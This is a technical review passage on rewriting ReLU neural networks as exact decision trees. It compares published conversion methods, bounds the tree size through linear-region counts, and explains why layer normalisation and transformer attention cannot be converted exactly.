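Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass published an exact conversion, the Exact-Convertible Decision Tree (EC-DT), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), two years before Aytekin's. One algorithm generates the full tree, and a second turns each leaf into a rule. The second algorithm goes through the network layer by layer. At each hidden layer, it adds one inequality per unit to the rule's conditions, sets the outgoing weights of units that are off to zero, and multiplies the matrices to get the next layer's expressions. The output formula becomes the rule's conclusion. The method then discards any rule whose conditions contradict each other.

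Their small example is a network for XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The tree has four cases, one of which is invalid. This happens, for example, when the two hidden units compute x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, which can't both be positive. The second algorithm, as printed, has the inequalities reversed. It attaches "> 0" to units that are off and "≤ 0" to units that are on, although the accompanying text defines the states correctly.

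Nguyen and colleagues also propose an approximate version, Extended C-Net. It converts every hidden layer except the last exactly, then uses C5, a standard algorithm for growing axis-aligned trees, to learn the relation between the last hidden layer's outputs and the class. Each C5 split compares one hidden unit's output with a threshold. Substituting the unit's affine formula turns the split into an oblique split on the inputs.

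In the example network, C5 would receive ReLU(u1) and ReLU(u2). On the branch where z1 and z2 are on, a split such as ReLU(u1) > 0.8 would become 2x1 − 3 > 0.8. However, the true class depends on whether ReLU(u1) exceeds ReLU(u2), which is a slanted boundary in C5's input space. Where both units are on, C5 can only approximate the boundary with steps, which causes the error.

They tested the methods on 18 data sets and on two networks that steer a simulated sheepdog. All networks had two hidden layers of five units each. The table shows fidelity and the average number of rules for some of these tasks. C5, in the second column, is a tree grown directly from the network's inputs and outputs.

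| Task | C5 | Extended C-Net | EC-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points near a circular boundary | 97.5%, 38.7 rules | 98.6%, 11.1 rules | 100%, 13.4 rules |
| Banknotes | 98.9%, 12.1 rules | 99.8%, 3.9 rules | 100%, 45.7 rules |
| Balance scale | 84.6%, 19.0 rules | 97.5%, 9.2 rules | 100%, 20.4 rules |
| Ionosphere | 95.9%, 7.6 rules | 93.3%, 2.9 rules | 100%, 28.0 rules |
| Sheepdog, driving | 92.7%, 1,098 rules | 98.3%, 347 rules | 100%, 282 rules |

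The exact method needed fewer rules than C5 on the circular boundary and the driving task, where C5's axis-aligned splits need many steps to follow a slanted or curved line. It needed more rules than C5 on simpler tasks. Its rules were also longer. On the circular task, each had 11 conditions, which matches the ten hidden units and one output, while the C5 rules had about two.

The 100% figure comes from test data, or from randomly sampled states for the sheepdog. The algorithm guarantees it for the full tree, but Nguyen and colleagues also describe a pruning step, the same one that C5 uses. Their rule counts suggest that the published trees omit or merge some regions. The breast-cancer data have 30 features, so all 32 on/off combinations of the five first-layer units are almost certainly feasible. A tree with one leaf per region would need at least 32 leaves, but the average for this data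 set was 11.4 rules. The test results alone therefore do not show that the published trees match the network everywhere.

### Aytekin's tree for a parabola

Aytekin derives the tree by multiplying each unit's slope, 1 or 0 for a ReLU, into the next layer's weights. Repeating this gives each layer an "effective" weight matrix that applies directly to the network's input. This matrix depends on the input only through the slopes in earlier layers, so the answers to earlier tests determine it. An activation function with k linear pieces would give each node k branches instead of two.

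To illustrate the result, Aytekin trained a network on 5,000 points of the curve y = x², with x between −2.5 and 2.5. The network has two hidden layers of two units each and uses leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.3 instead of replacing them with zero. Each of the four units still has two linear pieces, so the full tree has 2^4 = 16 leaves.

With a single input, every test reduces to a threshold on x. The two first-layer units switch at −1.16 and 0.32. The first unit of the second layer has four different thresholds, 1, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.39, depending on the branch. Most of them are irrelevant. The threshold of 0.54, for example, applies only to inputs between −1.16 and 0.32, none of which exceeds it. Removing such tests leaves four thresholds and five leaves:

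| Interval | Network output | Value at lower end | Value at upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 | none | 1.04 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 | 1.04 | −0.23 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 | −0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| x > 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 | 0.64 | none |

The last two columns are a check on the conversion. A ReLU or leaky ReLU network is continuous, so neighbouring pieces must have the same value at the threshold between them. The values agree to within 0.01, and the differences come from rounding in the published coefficients.

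The table also shows some of the network's errors. Its output is negative around x = 0.11, although no square is negative. The last piece continues as a straight line, so at x = 4 the network returns about 11 instead of 16. Aytekin notes that the network is less accurate outside the outer thresholds and that its pieces, unlike the parabola, are not symmetrical around zero.

#### The half-moon network and the cost comparison

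The second experiment uses points from two interlocking crescents, a common test problem called half-moons. The network again has four hidden units, but it takes two inputs and its final step chooses one of two classes. With a class test added at every leaf, the full tree would have 31 tests and 32 constant leaves. The cleaned tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves. Some of its regions fit the training data closely, while others contain no training data.

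Aytekin also compared the size of the trees and networks and the computation they need. For the parabola, the tree has 14 parameters and the network has 13. The tree needs an average of 2.6 comparisons and 2 multiplications or additions per input, while the network needs 4 comparisons and 16 multiplications or additions. The tree's parameters are its four thresholds and two coefficients for each of its five leaves. The average of 2.6 gives each leaf equal weight. One leaf takes one comparison to reach, and the other four take three each. If the inputs were spread evenly over the training interval, the average would be about 2.5.

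This comparison favours the tree partly because there is only one input, so each of the tree's tests compares x with a stored number and needs no arithmetic. With two inputs, every test requires a weighted sum. For the half-moons, Aytekin reports that the tree has 39 parameters and the network has 15. The tree uses 4.1 comparisons and 8.2 multiplications or additions, while the network uses 5 and 25.

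The last pair of figures seems to exaggerate the difference. Each test computes a weighted sum of two features plus a constant, which takes two multiplications and two additions, so 4.1 tests take about 16 operations, not 8.2. Counting the network's weighted sums the same way gives 20, and this method also reproduces the 16 reported for the parabola network. By this count, the tree would save less than a fifth of the arithmetic while storing more than twice as many parameters.

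### What the proofs cover

Villani and McBurney set out to prove Aytekin's observation formally. They define a *multivariate regression tree* as a binary tree in which the two branches below each node correspond to a half-space and its complement, and each leaf stores a linear model. Their theorem is that every feed-forward ReLU network has an equivalent tree of this kind. The output may be a list of numbers, so the theorem also covers networks with several scores. The proof assigns each activation pattern to a path and stores the local affine map for that pattern in the leaf at the end of the path.

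The proof mistakenly matches the tree's nodes one-to-one with the network's neurons. Each neuron corresponds to a level of the tree, so the example network has four hidden units but 15 tests. The formula for a region also reverses the sign of the weights for a unit that is off, but not the sign of its bias. For z2 in the example network, this would give x1 + x2 < −2 instead of x1 + x2 ≤ 2. The theorem still holds despite both slips, because it requires only a half-space and its complement at each node.

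Nguyen and colleagues give an algorithm and describe it as complete and sound, but do not state a theorem of this kind. Their networks are classifiers, with one output for two classes or one output per class for more. Chang and colleagues prove a theorem that, for classifiers that use argmax, the tree selects the same class as the network at every input, provided that both break ties in the same way. The theorem covers only the selected class because their leaves do not keep the scores. Monke and colleagues cover both regression and classification. They store the last affine map at the leaf and apply the network's final activation function, such as tanh, to its result.

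The treatments of biases differ mainly in how explicit they are. Nguyen and colleagues, like Villani and McBurney, carry a separate bias term through the layers. Aytekin leaves biases out of the equations but notes that they can be included by appending a 1 to each layer's input. Monke and colleagues write out the matrices this requires. In the example network, the first layer's matrix gains a row (1, 0, 0), which copies the 1 to the next layer. Its other rows become (0, 1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1), where the bias is the first entry of each. Because ReLU(1) = 1, the added 1 passes through every layer unchanged.

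Monke and colleagues criticise earlier work for possible gaps in rigour, such as leaving out bias terms and the offsets of activation functions. For ReLU networks, this criticism is more about presentation than substance. Aytekin's remark about the appended 1 is correct, and the algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues includes the biases explicitly. Offsets matter only for activation functions with a linear piece that would not pass through the origin if extended, and both pieces of a ReLU pass through it. None of these proofs makes the tree small, and Villani and McBurney say that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge.

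## How large is the equivalent tree, and can it be made smaller?

The full tree for a network with N hidden units has 2^N leaves, or about 10^15 for 50 units. In the example network, half of the leaves were unreachable, and that share is much higher in larger networks with few inputs. How many leaves an exact conversion must keep depends on the number of feasible activation patterns, which depends heavily on the number of inputs.

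### The regions of a single layer

With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a line. A new line crosses each of the k existing lines at most once, so the crossings cut it into at most k + 1 pieces. Each piece splits one region in two. Starting from one region, n lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions, which is 56 for ten units.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. With n units and d inputs, one layer has at most

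C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n units. For ten units and two inputs, the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, as before. Chang and colleagues, who use this count to bound the size of their trees, note that it grows on the order of n^d/d!.

| Units in the layer | 2^n | Most regions, 2 inputs | Most regions, 4 inputs | Most regions, 10 inputs |
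|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 386 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 6,196 | 616,666 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1,276 | 251,176 | 1.3 × 10^10 |

The sum equals 2^n when the layer has at least as many inputs as units. A layer of 50 units that takes a 784-pixel image as input can therefore have up to 2^50 regions, or about 10^15, while the same layer with two inputs can have at most 1,276.

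### What depth can add

Inside each region of the first layer, the second layer's pre-activations are affine in the input, so its units cut that region the same way first-layer units cut the input space. Multiplying the maximum number of regions for each layer therefore gives an upper bound for the whole network. For the example network, this bound is 4 × 4 = 16, which is no better than 2^4.

Serra and colleagues (2018) derived a tighter bound, which Montens reproduces in a 2025–26 master's thesis, *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network*. It accounts for the fact that units that are off output zero. In the example network, if both first-layer units are on, the second layer receives two varying inputs and can make at most four pieces. If only one is on, the second layer receives one varying input, and two thresholds on it make at most three pieces. If both are off, the second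 layer receives constants and makes no cut, leaving one piece. The bound is 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11. The true count is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8, because one combination is impossible when both units are on, u1 and u2 switch at the same place when only z1 is on, and u2 never switches when only z2 is on.

Depth can nevertheless increase the count enormously. Montúfar and colleagues showed in 2014 that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width, a result that Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*, summarise. A small network with one input illustrates how this happens. Two units can compute

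t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Feeding the result into another such pair of units gives a function that rises and falls twice, and every further pair doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers of two units make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 units can make at most 21 on the whole line.

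Any tree that computes this function needs at least 1,024 leaves. With one input, each leaf covers an interval and holds one linear formula, and the function has 1,024 linear pieces, with the slope changing at every bend. The network needs only 20 hidden units because it reuses the same fold at every layer, whereas a tree needs a separate leaf for each resulting piece.

### Counts in trained networks

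The folding network depends on carefully chosen weights. According to Kumano and Akutsu, another 2019 paper by Hanin and Rolnick showed that with random initial weights, the average number of regions along any curve through the input space grows only linearly. This suggests that exponential growth is rare in practice. For a whole input space with d dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick suggested a typical count of about N^d/d!, where N is the total number of hidden units, however they are arranged in layers.

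Montens tested this by training each configuration of a small network five times, converting the trained networks into trees, removing impossible branches and counting the leaves. On the half-moon data, which have two inputs, the count grew roughly as N to the power 1.99 for one-layer networks and 2.15 for five-layer networks. On the iris data, which have four inputs, the exponents were between 4.21 and 4.36 for one to three layers. The exponent was close to the number of inputs, and depth had little effect on it. At 50 units, the fitted curves for the half-moon data give about 1,350 regions for one layer and 1,930 for five.

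These figures are approximate. The one-layer value of 1,350 exceeds the geometric maximum of 1,276, so the counts may include the extra splits that determine the class. The networks were small, with at most about 50 units for the half-moons and fewer than 25 for the irises. Montens also offers a proof that the expected count is 2[C(N − 1, 0) + … + C(N − 1, d)], but this formula can't be correct as stated. It gives four regions for two units in one layer with one input, but two thresholds divide a line into at most three. It gives about twice the one-layer maximum when there are many units.

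The measurements suggest that exact trees are feasible for networks with two or four inputs and a few dozen units, but not for images, where the exponent would be in the hundreds.

### A small network that needs a huge tree

Even a tree with no impossible branches can be exponentially larger than its network. The standard example is the maximum of n numbers. A network can compute the larger of two numbers as

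max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The larger of two numbers a and b is b + ReLU(a − b). An ordinary layer can't pass b on unchanged, but it can carry it as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), so each comparison takes three units. A knockout tournament finds the maximum of 16 numbers in 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons, or 45 units in four layers. If connections can skip layers, each comparison needs only one unit, so the maximum of n numbers takes n − 1 units.

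A tree that finds the maximum of n numbers by comparing two of them at each node has at least 2^(n−1) leaves. On the path to a leaf that returns x1, every other number must lose at least one comparison. If x2 lost none, raising it above all the others would change no answer on the path, and the leaf would return the wrong number. Each comparison has only one loser, so the path contains at least n − 1 comparisons. The same argument applies to every leaf that can be reached. Removing tests with only one possible answer therefore leaves a tree in which every test has two branches and every leaf is at depth n − 1 or more, and such a tree has at least 2^(n−1) leaves. For 16 numbers, that is 32,768 leaves, compared with 45 hidden units in the ReLU network.

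Allowing oblique splits, not just comparisons of two numbers, doesn't reduce the minimum tree size. Grigoriev, Karpinski and Yao (1998), in *An Exponential Lower Bound on the Size of Algebraic Decision Trees*, note that 2^(n−1) is also the minimum for trees with linear tests, even if the tree may be wrong on a set of inputs with zero volume. By Farkas's lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, if the tests on a path guarantee that x1 is at least x2, then x1 − x2 must be a non-negative combination of the weighted sums in those tests, up to a constant. The same applies to x1 − x3, x1 − x4 and so on. These n − 1 differences are linearly independent, so a path needs at least n − 1 tests to produce them all.

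The argument fails for curved tests, because a single quadratic test showing that x1 is greater than 1 + x2² + … + xn² establishes that x1 is the maximum. Grigoriev and colleagues proved by other means that the size remains exponential for polynomial tests of any fixed degree. For quadratic tests, their bound grows as about 2^(0.47n). Their theorem covers trees with three branches per test, for less than, equal to and greater than zero. They only conjectured an exponential bound for curved tests with two branches. The oblique trees that come from ReLU networks use linear tests, for which the question is settled.

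The tree is large because it has to repeat the same formulas on many branches, not because the function is complicated. The maximum of n numbers has only n formulas, x1 to xn, and each applies on one convex region. A flat list therefore needs n rows with n − 1 inequalities each, or 240 inequalities in total for 16 numbers.

### Removing branches that no input can reach

The safest way to shrink a converted tree is to leave out impossible branches. Chang and colleagues do this during construction by splitting a node only on a test where both outcomes are possible. They use the earliest hidden unit in the network that meets this condition. When no hidden unit does, they split on the difference between two class scores, and when only one class can win, they make the node a leaf.

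The algorithm follows one branch down to a leaf before it returns to unexplored branches. It checks the conditions with linear programs, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of nodes it keeps.

The size bound follows from the region counts above. The number of leaves is at most the product of the binomial sums for all hidden layers, multiplied by 2^(K−1) for K classes. With H hidden layers of width w, this grows on the order of

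(w^d/d!)^H · 2^K.

Chang and colleagues describe this bound as polynomial in the width w, which is correct if the numbers of inputs, layers and classes stay fixed. However, the exponent of w is d times H, so the bound grows exponentially as inputs or layers are added. The bound in their theorem is even looser because its exponent also counts the input and output layers.

Two of their test problems show how much the exponent matters. In MountainCar, a controller receives a car's position and speed and has to drive it up a hill. With two hidden layers of 32 units, each binomial sum is 1 + 32 + 496 = 529, so the bound before the class tests is 529², or about 280,000 leaves, compared with 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, in the full tree. In CartPole, a controller receives four numbers and has to balance a pole on a cart. With two hidden layers of eight units, the bound is 163², or about 26,600 leaves,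 compared with 65,536 in the full tree. Doubling the width of a wide network would multiply the bound by about 16 in MountainCar and by about 256 in CartPole.

Chang and colleagues converted every controller they tried in less than a minute. The reduction relative to the full tree increased with the number of layers. The CartPole trees grew faster than the MountainCar trees, which they attribute to CartPole's larger number of inputs. The method is practical for controllers with a handful of inputs, and it is exact everywhere. But it can't remove feasible patterns, and a network with hundreds of inputs may have too many of them to list.

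### Keeping only the patterns in the data

Monke and colleagues avoid this limit with an algorithm called Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation (RENTT), which builds branches only for patterns that training examples produce. It passes the examples through the network one layer at a time and records each different pattern found so far. For each pattern, it multiplies out the weights to get the tests for the next layer, then creates a node that stores those tests and the examples that reach it. It never creates the other branches, so it doesn't need linear programs.

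The tree can't have more leaves than training examples, no matter how many hidden units the network has. The iris data contain 150 flowers, for example, so a tree built from them has at most 150 leaves.

Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with the exact algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues on three small classification data sets: iris, diabetes and car evaluation. They trained ten networks of each size and converted each network using five different samples of the data. They fitted a power law, a · N^b, where N is the number of hidden units, to the results for the larger networks. The extrapolated figures depend on these curves continuing to 10,000 hidden units.

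| | RENTT | Algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime exponent b | 1.3 to 1.5 | 18.9 to 19.0 |
| Memory exponent b | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8.6 to 8.7 |
| Extrapolated runtime, 10,000 units | about 3 to 30 minutes | about 6 × 10^49 years |
| Extrapolated memory, 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | 2 to 4 × 10^23 GB |

At the upper end of the range, even RENTT would need more than the workstation's 96 GB of memory. The extrapolation is also long, and Monke and colleagues acknowledge that memory use remains high.

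The exponent of 19 for the older algorithm has little meaning as a growth rate, because a tree that doubles in size with each added unit grows exponentially, not as a power law. On the log-log plot used for the fit, the slope of the tree-size curve rises steadily, passing 19 at about 27 units. If the doubling continued, the algorithm would need far more than 10^49 years for a network with 10,000 units.

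The two algorithms also build different trees. The older one aims to cover every feasible pattern, while RENTT covers at most one per training example. Most of the saving comes from building a smaller tree, which is exact on the data rather than everywhere. Monke and colleagues report that network and tree outputs match to machine precision, but a match in regions that the data reach doesn't show whether the outputs match elsewhere.

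Suppose the training data for the example network are (3, 1), (2, −1) and (0, 1). They produce three patterns, so the tree has three leaves, with the formulas 2x1 − 2x2 − 2, x1 − x2 − 1 and −1. The input (3, 0) turns the first three units on but u2 off, which none of the examples did, so the tree has no leaf for it. If the test for u2 had been deleted to save space, the input would reach the first leaf and receive 4 instead of the correct value, 3. Avoiding such errors requires keeping the tests, detecting when a branch is missing and adding it. Monke and colleagues allow for adding branches, but this requires the original network's weights.

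How often a tree built from the training data would need additions depends on the network. In the credit network of Sudjianto and colleagues, almost every training example had its own region, so the tree would have thousands of leaves, and many new applicants would probably still fall into regions it does not cover.

### Merging regions with equal or similar formulas

A third way to save space is to merge regions that have the same formula. In the example network, merging the two leaves with the formula x1 − x2 − 1 gives a tree with 6 tests and 7 leaves. No smaller tree with linear leaves can reproduce y, because the network has seven different affine maps and each leaf can hold only one.

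Merging is harder when equal formulas lie on distant branches. A tree for the maximum of three numbers first compares x1 with x2 and then compares the larger one with x3. Two of its four leaves return x3, one on each side of the root. A tree can't combine these leaves, but a decision diagram can, because it allows several branches to lead to the same node. The diagram only has to track which number is the largest so far. For n numbers it needs n(n − 1)/2 tests and n leaves, so 16 numbers take 120 tests, compared with at least 32,767 in a tree.

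Kumano and Akutsu give another example, the parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones among d bits is odd. With axis-aligned tests, a decision diagram needs a number of nodes proportional to d, while a tree needs a number proportional to 2^d. Part of this difference is due to the type of split, since an oblique tree can test the sum of the bits against 0.5, 1.5 and so on, and needs only d + 1 leaves. The maximum is a better example for ReLU networks because oblique splits don't shorten its tree.

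Merging regions whose formulas are only similar introduces an error. In the example network, y is −2 where x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 3. In the neighbouring strip, y falls from −1 to −2 as x1 + x2 rises from 2 to 3. Using −2 for both regions removes a leaf and changes y by up to 1, but never changes the class. Sudjianto and colleagues went much further and reduced their credit network to a single logistic regression. That regression is a surrogate, so one has to measure how well it agrees with the network.

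### The smallest tree for the example network

If only the class matters, the example network needs far fewer than seven leaves, because the single test x1 − x2 > 1 decides it. One can confirm this region by region:

| z1, z2, u1, u2 | Output y | Sign of y | Is x1 − x2 > 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on, on | 2(x1 − x2 − 1) | positive exactly when x1 − x2 > 1 | same condition |
| on, on, on, off | 2x1 − 3 | positive, since x1 > 1.5 | yes, since x1 > 1.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 |
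| on, on, off, on | 1 − 2x2 | negative, since x2 > 0.5 | no, since x1 ≤ 1.5 and x2 > 0.5 |
| on, off, on, off | x1 − x2 − 1 | positive | yes, by the region's boundary |
| on, off, off, on | x1 − x2 − 1 | negative | no, by the region's boundary |
| off, on, on, on | −2 | negative | no, since x1 ≤ x2 |
| off, on, off, on | 1 − x1 − x2 | negative, since x1 + x2 > 2 | no, since x1 ≤ x2 |
| off, off, off, on | −1 | negative | no, since x1 ≤ x2 |

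The output is positive when u1 is positive and greater than u2. Since u1 − u2 = 2h1 − 2, u1 is greater than u2 exactly when h1 > 1. In that case u1 = h1 + h2 − 1 is also positive, because h2 is never negative. The output is therefore positive exactly when h1 > 1, which is equivalent to x1 − x2 > 1, so the second unit of the first layer has no influence on the class.

The smallest tree for the class therefore has two leaves, compared with nine in the cleaned conversion. Removing impossible branches can't close this gap, because all eight regions exist, and merging equal formulas removes only one of them. The small tree is possible because most of the boundaries affect the value of y but not its sign.

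The list of regions lets one check exactly whether a proposed small tree matches the network, by using linear programs to search each region for an input that the two classify differently. Finding the smallest tree is much harder. A single leaf is enough only if the network gives every input the same class, and even deciding that is as hard as Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

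To see why, take a formula with m clauses, where each clause is true if at least one of its terms is true, and each term is a variable or its negation. Let each input, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, represent one variable. The network scores each clause as the smaller of 1 and the sum of its terms, where a negated variable counts as 1 − x. It adds up these scores and subtracts m · min(x, 1 − x) for each variable, so that a value between 0 and 1 never gives a higher output than the nearer of 0 and 1 would. It then subtracts m − 0.5. ReLU units can compute every part of this, and the output is positive for some input exactly when the formula can be made true.

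No known algorithm solves satisfiability efficiently in every case, so no known algorithm finds the smallest equivalent tree efficiently for every network. An exhaustive search may still be feasible for a network with few regions. For the maximum of n numbers, even the smallest tree has 2^(n−1) leaves.

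## Which architectures can be rewritten exactly?

A network can be converted into a tree if every layer becomes affine once the results of a finite number of linear tests are known. Fully connected ReLU layers, convolution, skip connections, max pooling and simple recurrence meet this condition. Layer normalisation, smooth activation functions and attention, all of which language models rely on, do not.

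### Convolution, skip connections and leaky ReLU

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over an image and computes a weighted sum at every position, using the same weights each time. Each position acts as a hidden unit whose weights are zero for all pixels outside the filter's window. For four inputs in a row and the filter (1, −1), the weight matrix has the rows (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). Monke and colleagues build such a matrix for convolutions with several colour channels and filters, and then treat the layer like any other.

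The tree loses the compactness that a convolutional network gets from sharing a filter across positions. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights and a bias, but it fits into a 28 × 28 image at 26 × 26 = 676 positions, and each position adds a level to the full tree. The first layer's tests are still short because each involves only nine pixels.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output and introduces no new tests. Without biases, x + W2 ReLU(W1 x) becomes (I + W2 D W1)x for a fixed activation pattern, where I is the identity matrix.

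For a leaky ReLU, D contains the smaller slope instead of 0. With a slope of 0.3 in the example network, the input (0, 1) keeps its activation pattern, but its local affine map changes from y = −1 to y = 0.18x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.88. Both coefficients are nonzero because units that are off still output 0.3 times their input.

### Max pooling and recurrence

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. Finding it takes comparisons, which are linear tests. For the four values a, b, c and d, Monke and colleagues use all six pairs:

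a > b, a > c, a > d, b > c, b > d and c > d.

In their worked example, a window holds 1, 2, −1 and −4. The first comparison fails and the other five succeed, so the second value is the largest and the pooling step becomes multiplication by the row (0, 1, 0, 0).

Comparing every pair among four different values takes six tests. Their answers have 64 combinations, but only 24 are consistent, one for each ranking of the values. The network uses only the largest value, so the full ranking is unnecessary. The tree can compare the values in two pairs and then compare the larger value from each pair, which takes three tests on each path and gives eight leaves.

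Pooling the 676 filter outputs in 2 × 2 windows gives 169 windows, which add 507 levels to the tree. If the network applies ReLU before pooling, swapping the two steps doesn't change the result, because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. After the swap, the tree needs 169 ReLU tests for this filter instead of 676.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and feeds its hidden state back in at the next step. Converting it starts with unrolling it into a feed-forward network that has a copy of the layer for every time step. For a single unit that starts at 0 and computes h(t) = ReLU(h(t−1) + x(t)), the first test is x(1) > 0. If this holds, the second test is x(1) + x(2) > 0. Otherwise, it is x(2) > 0.

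The copies in an unrolled recurrent network share their weights, but each has its own on/off states, so Monke and colleagues multiply the depth of the tree by the number of time steps. With ten units and 20 steps, the full tree has 200 levels and about 1.6 × 10^60 leaves. Many recurrent networks use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, and unrolling does not make those networks piecewise linear.

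### Normalisation

Normalisation layers rescale the numbers inside a network to keep them in a similar range. Aytekin does not analyse them separately, arguing that "popular normalization layers are linear" and merge into a neighbouring layer after training. This is true of batch normalisation, which uses a stored mean and standard deviation after training. If these are 1 and 2, a pre-activation of 2x1 − 3 becomes (2x1 − 3 − 1)/2 = x1 − 2, which is still affine.

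It is false of layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers. This method subtracts the mean of the numbers in the layer and divides by their standard deviation, and it computes both afresh for every input. If the layer holds −1, 1 and t, the third output is

2t/√(6 + 2t²).

At t = 1, 2 and 3 this is about 0.71, 1.07 and 1.22, whereas an affine function would rise in equal steps. The curve has no straight segment, so no finite set of affine pieces can reproduce it.

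Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, prove that layer normalisation is nonlinear. Their network for XOR has no activation functions. In effect, it maps each input to the point ((x1 − x2)/√2, 0.5) and divides that point by its distance from the origin. The second coordinate is then 1 if the two inputs are equal and about 0.58 if they differ. If layer normalisation were linear, this network would convert into a single affine leaf, which cannot compute XOR. Ni and colleagues also prove that a network without activation functions can fit any labelling of a finite set of examples, using three units per layer and enough normalisation layers. RMSNorm, a simpler variant used in the Llama 3 language models, doesn't subtract the mean but keeps the division, so it is nonlinear too.

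### Smooth activation functions

Aytekin claims that a network "with any activation function" has an equivalent tree. For smooth functions such as tanh, Aytekin treats the curve as having infinitely many linear pieces, so a single unit already gives its node infinitely many branches. Aytekin concedes that this "might not be a useful result". The result is also nearly trivial, because a tree with a separate leaf for every input can represent any function.

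A finite tree requires a piecewise linear approximation of the activation function. With r pieces per unit and N units, the full tree has r^N leaves. Monke and colleagues consider this infeasible for hidden layers, but they do not quantify the error. By a standard bound, the error for tanh is at most about 0.096h² when straight segments of width h connect points on the curve. The table shows results for the example network with tanh in place of ReLU, where tanh is approximated by such segments between −3 and 3 and a flat piece on either side.

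| Segment width | Pieces per unit | Error per unit, at most | Error in y, at most | Leaves in the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.024 | 0.14 | 38,416 |
| 0.25 | 26 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 456,976 |

The error in y can be six times the error of one unit, because y combines two second-layer units, each of which adds its own error to the errors of two first-layer units. Halving the length of the segments cuts the error to about a quarter, but when there are many pieces, it also multiplies the size of the full tree by nearly 2^N. The ReLU version has only 16 leaves and no error.

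### Why transformers fall outside

A transformer, the architecture of most language models, turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers combine information from different positions in the text. Small feed-forward networks, or MLPs, between the attention layers process each position separately.

If the rows of a matrix X hold the vectors for all positions, an attention head computes P X W, where W is a fixed matrix and P contains the attention weights. To get these weights, the head multiplies learned transformations of the vectors at each pair of positions and applies a softmax. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) points out that the result is not linear in X because P depends on X. Even if we fix which ReLU units are on in the MLPs, P and X both still depend on the input, so the head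 remains nonlinear.

No continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces equals standard attention on all inputs. Such a function has a steepest piece, but Kim and colleagues prove that the slope of standard attention has no upper limit when the inputs are unbounded. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still cites this theorem. For example, suppose three positions hold the single numbers x, c and −c, and all learned weights are 1. At x = 0, the slope of the first output with respect to x is (2c² + 1)/3, which is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100.

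The slope is bounded if the inputs are bounded, as Kim and colleagues note, but an exact rewriting is still impossible. Attention is built from sums, products and ratios of exponentials. If a function of this kind is affine on even a tiny region, it must be affine everywhere, and attention is not.

A language model accepts only finitely many token sequences up to a given length, so one could still list its answer to each. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of length ten. A tree that stored all these answers would be exact, but it would be a lookup table, like the infinite tree for tanh.

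A single MLP with one hidden ReLU layer can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree, but the tree tests the vector that enters the MLP, not the words of the text. The tree would also be enormous. If the layer has 768 inputs and 768 of its hidden units have linearly independent weights, at least 2^768 (about 10^231) activation patterns are feasible. Even this rewrite is impossible for many recent models because their MLPs use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

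### Linear maps for a single input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, takes a different route and writes a model's output for one text as an exact linear function of the embeddings. The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear step has the form A(x) · x, a factor that depends on the input times the input itself. Golden runs the model once and then holds these factors at the values they took:

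- In normalisation, the divisor becomes a constant.
- In attention, the weights in P become constants, and only the vectors they multiply remain variable.
- In the activation function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), the sigmoid becomes a constant.

The remaining computation is linear, so standard software for computing gradients can extract one matrix per token. The output is the sum of each matrix times its token's embedding. For Llama 3.2 3B, whose embeddings have 3,072 numbers, the matrices for an eight-token text have about 75 million entries in total.

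Golden tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and found relative errors of around 10^−6 at 32-bit precision. A later version, Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10^−13 at double precision. These errors confirm that the algebra and the code are correct, but they apply only to the input at which Golden computed the matrices.

At x = 2 the sigmoid is about 0.88, so the linear map for Swish is 0.88x, which gives the correct output of 1.76. At x = 1 the same map gives 0.88, while Swish gives 0.73. The coefficient also differs from the slope of Swish at x = 2, which is 1.09. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the coefficients are the true slopes and hold for every input throughout an activation region.

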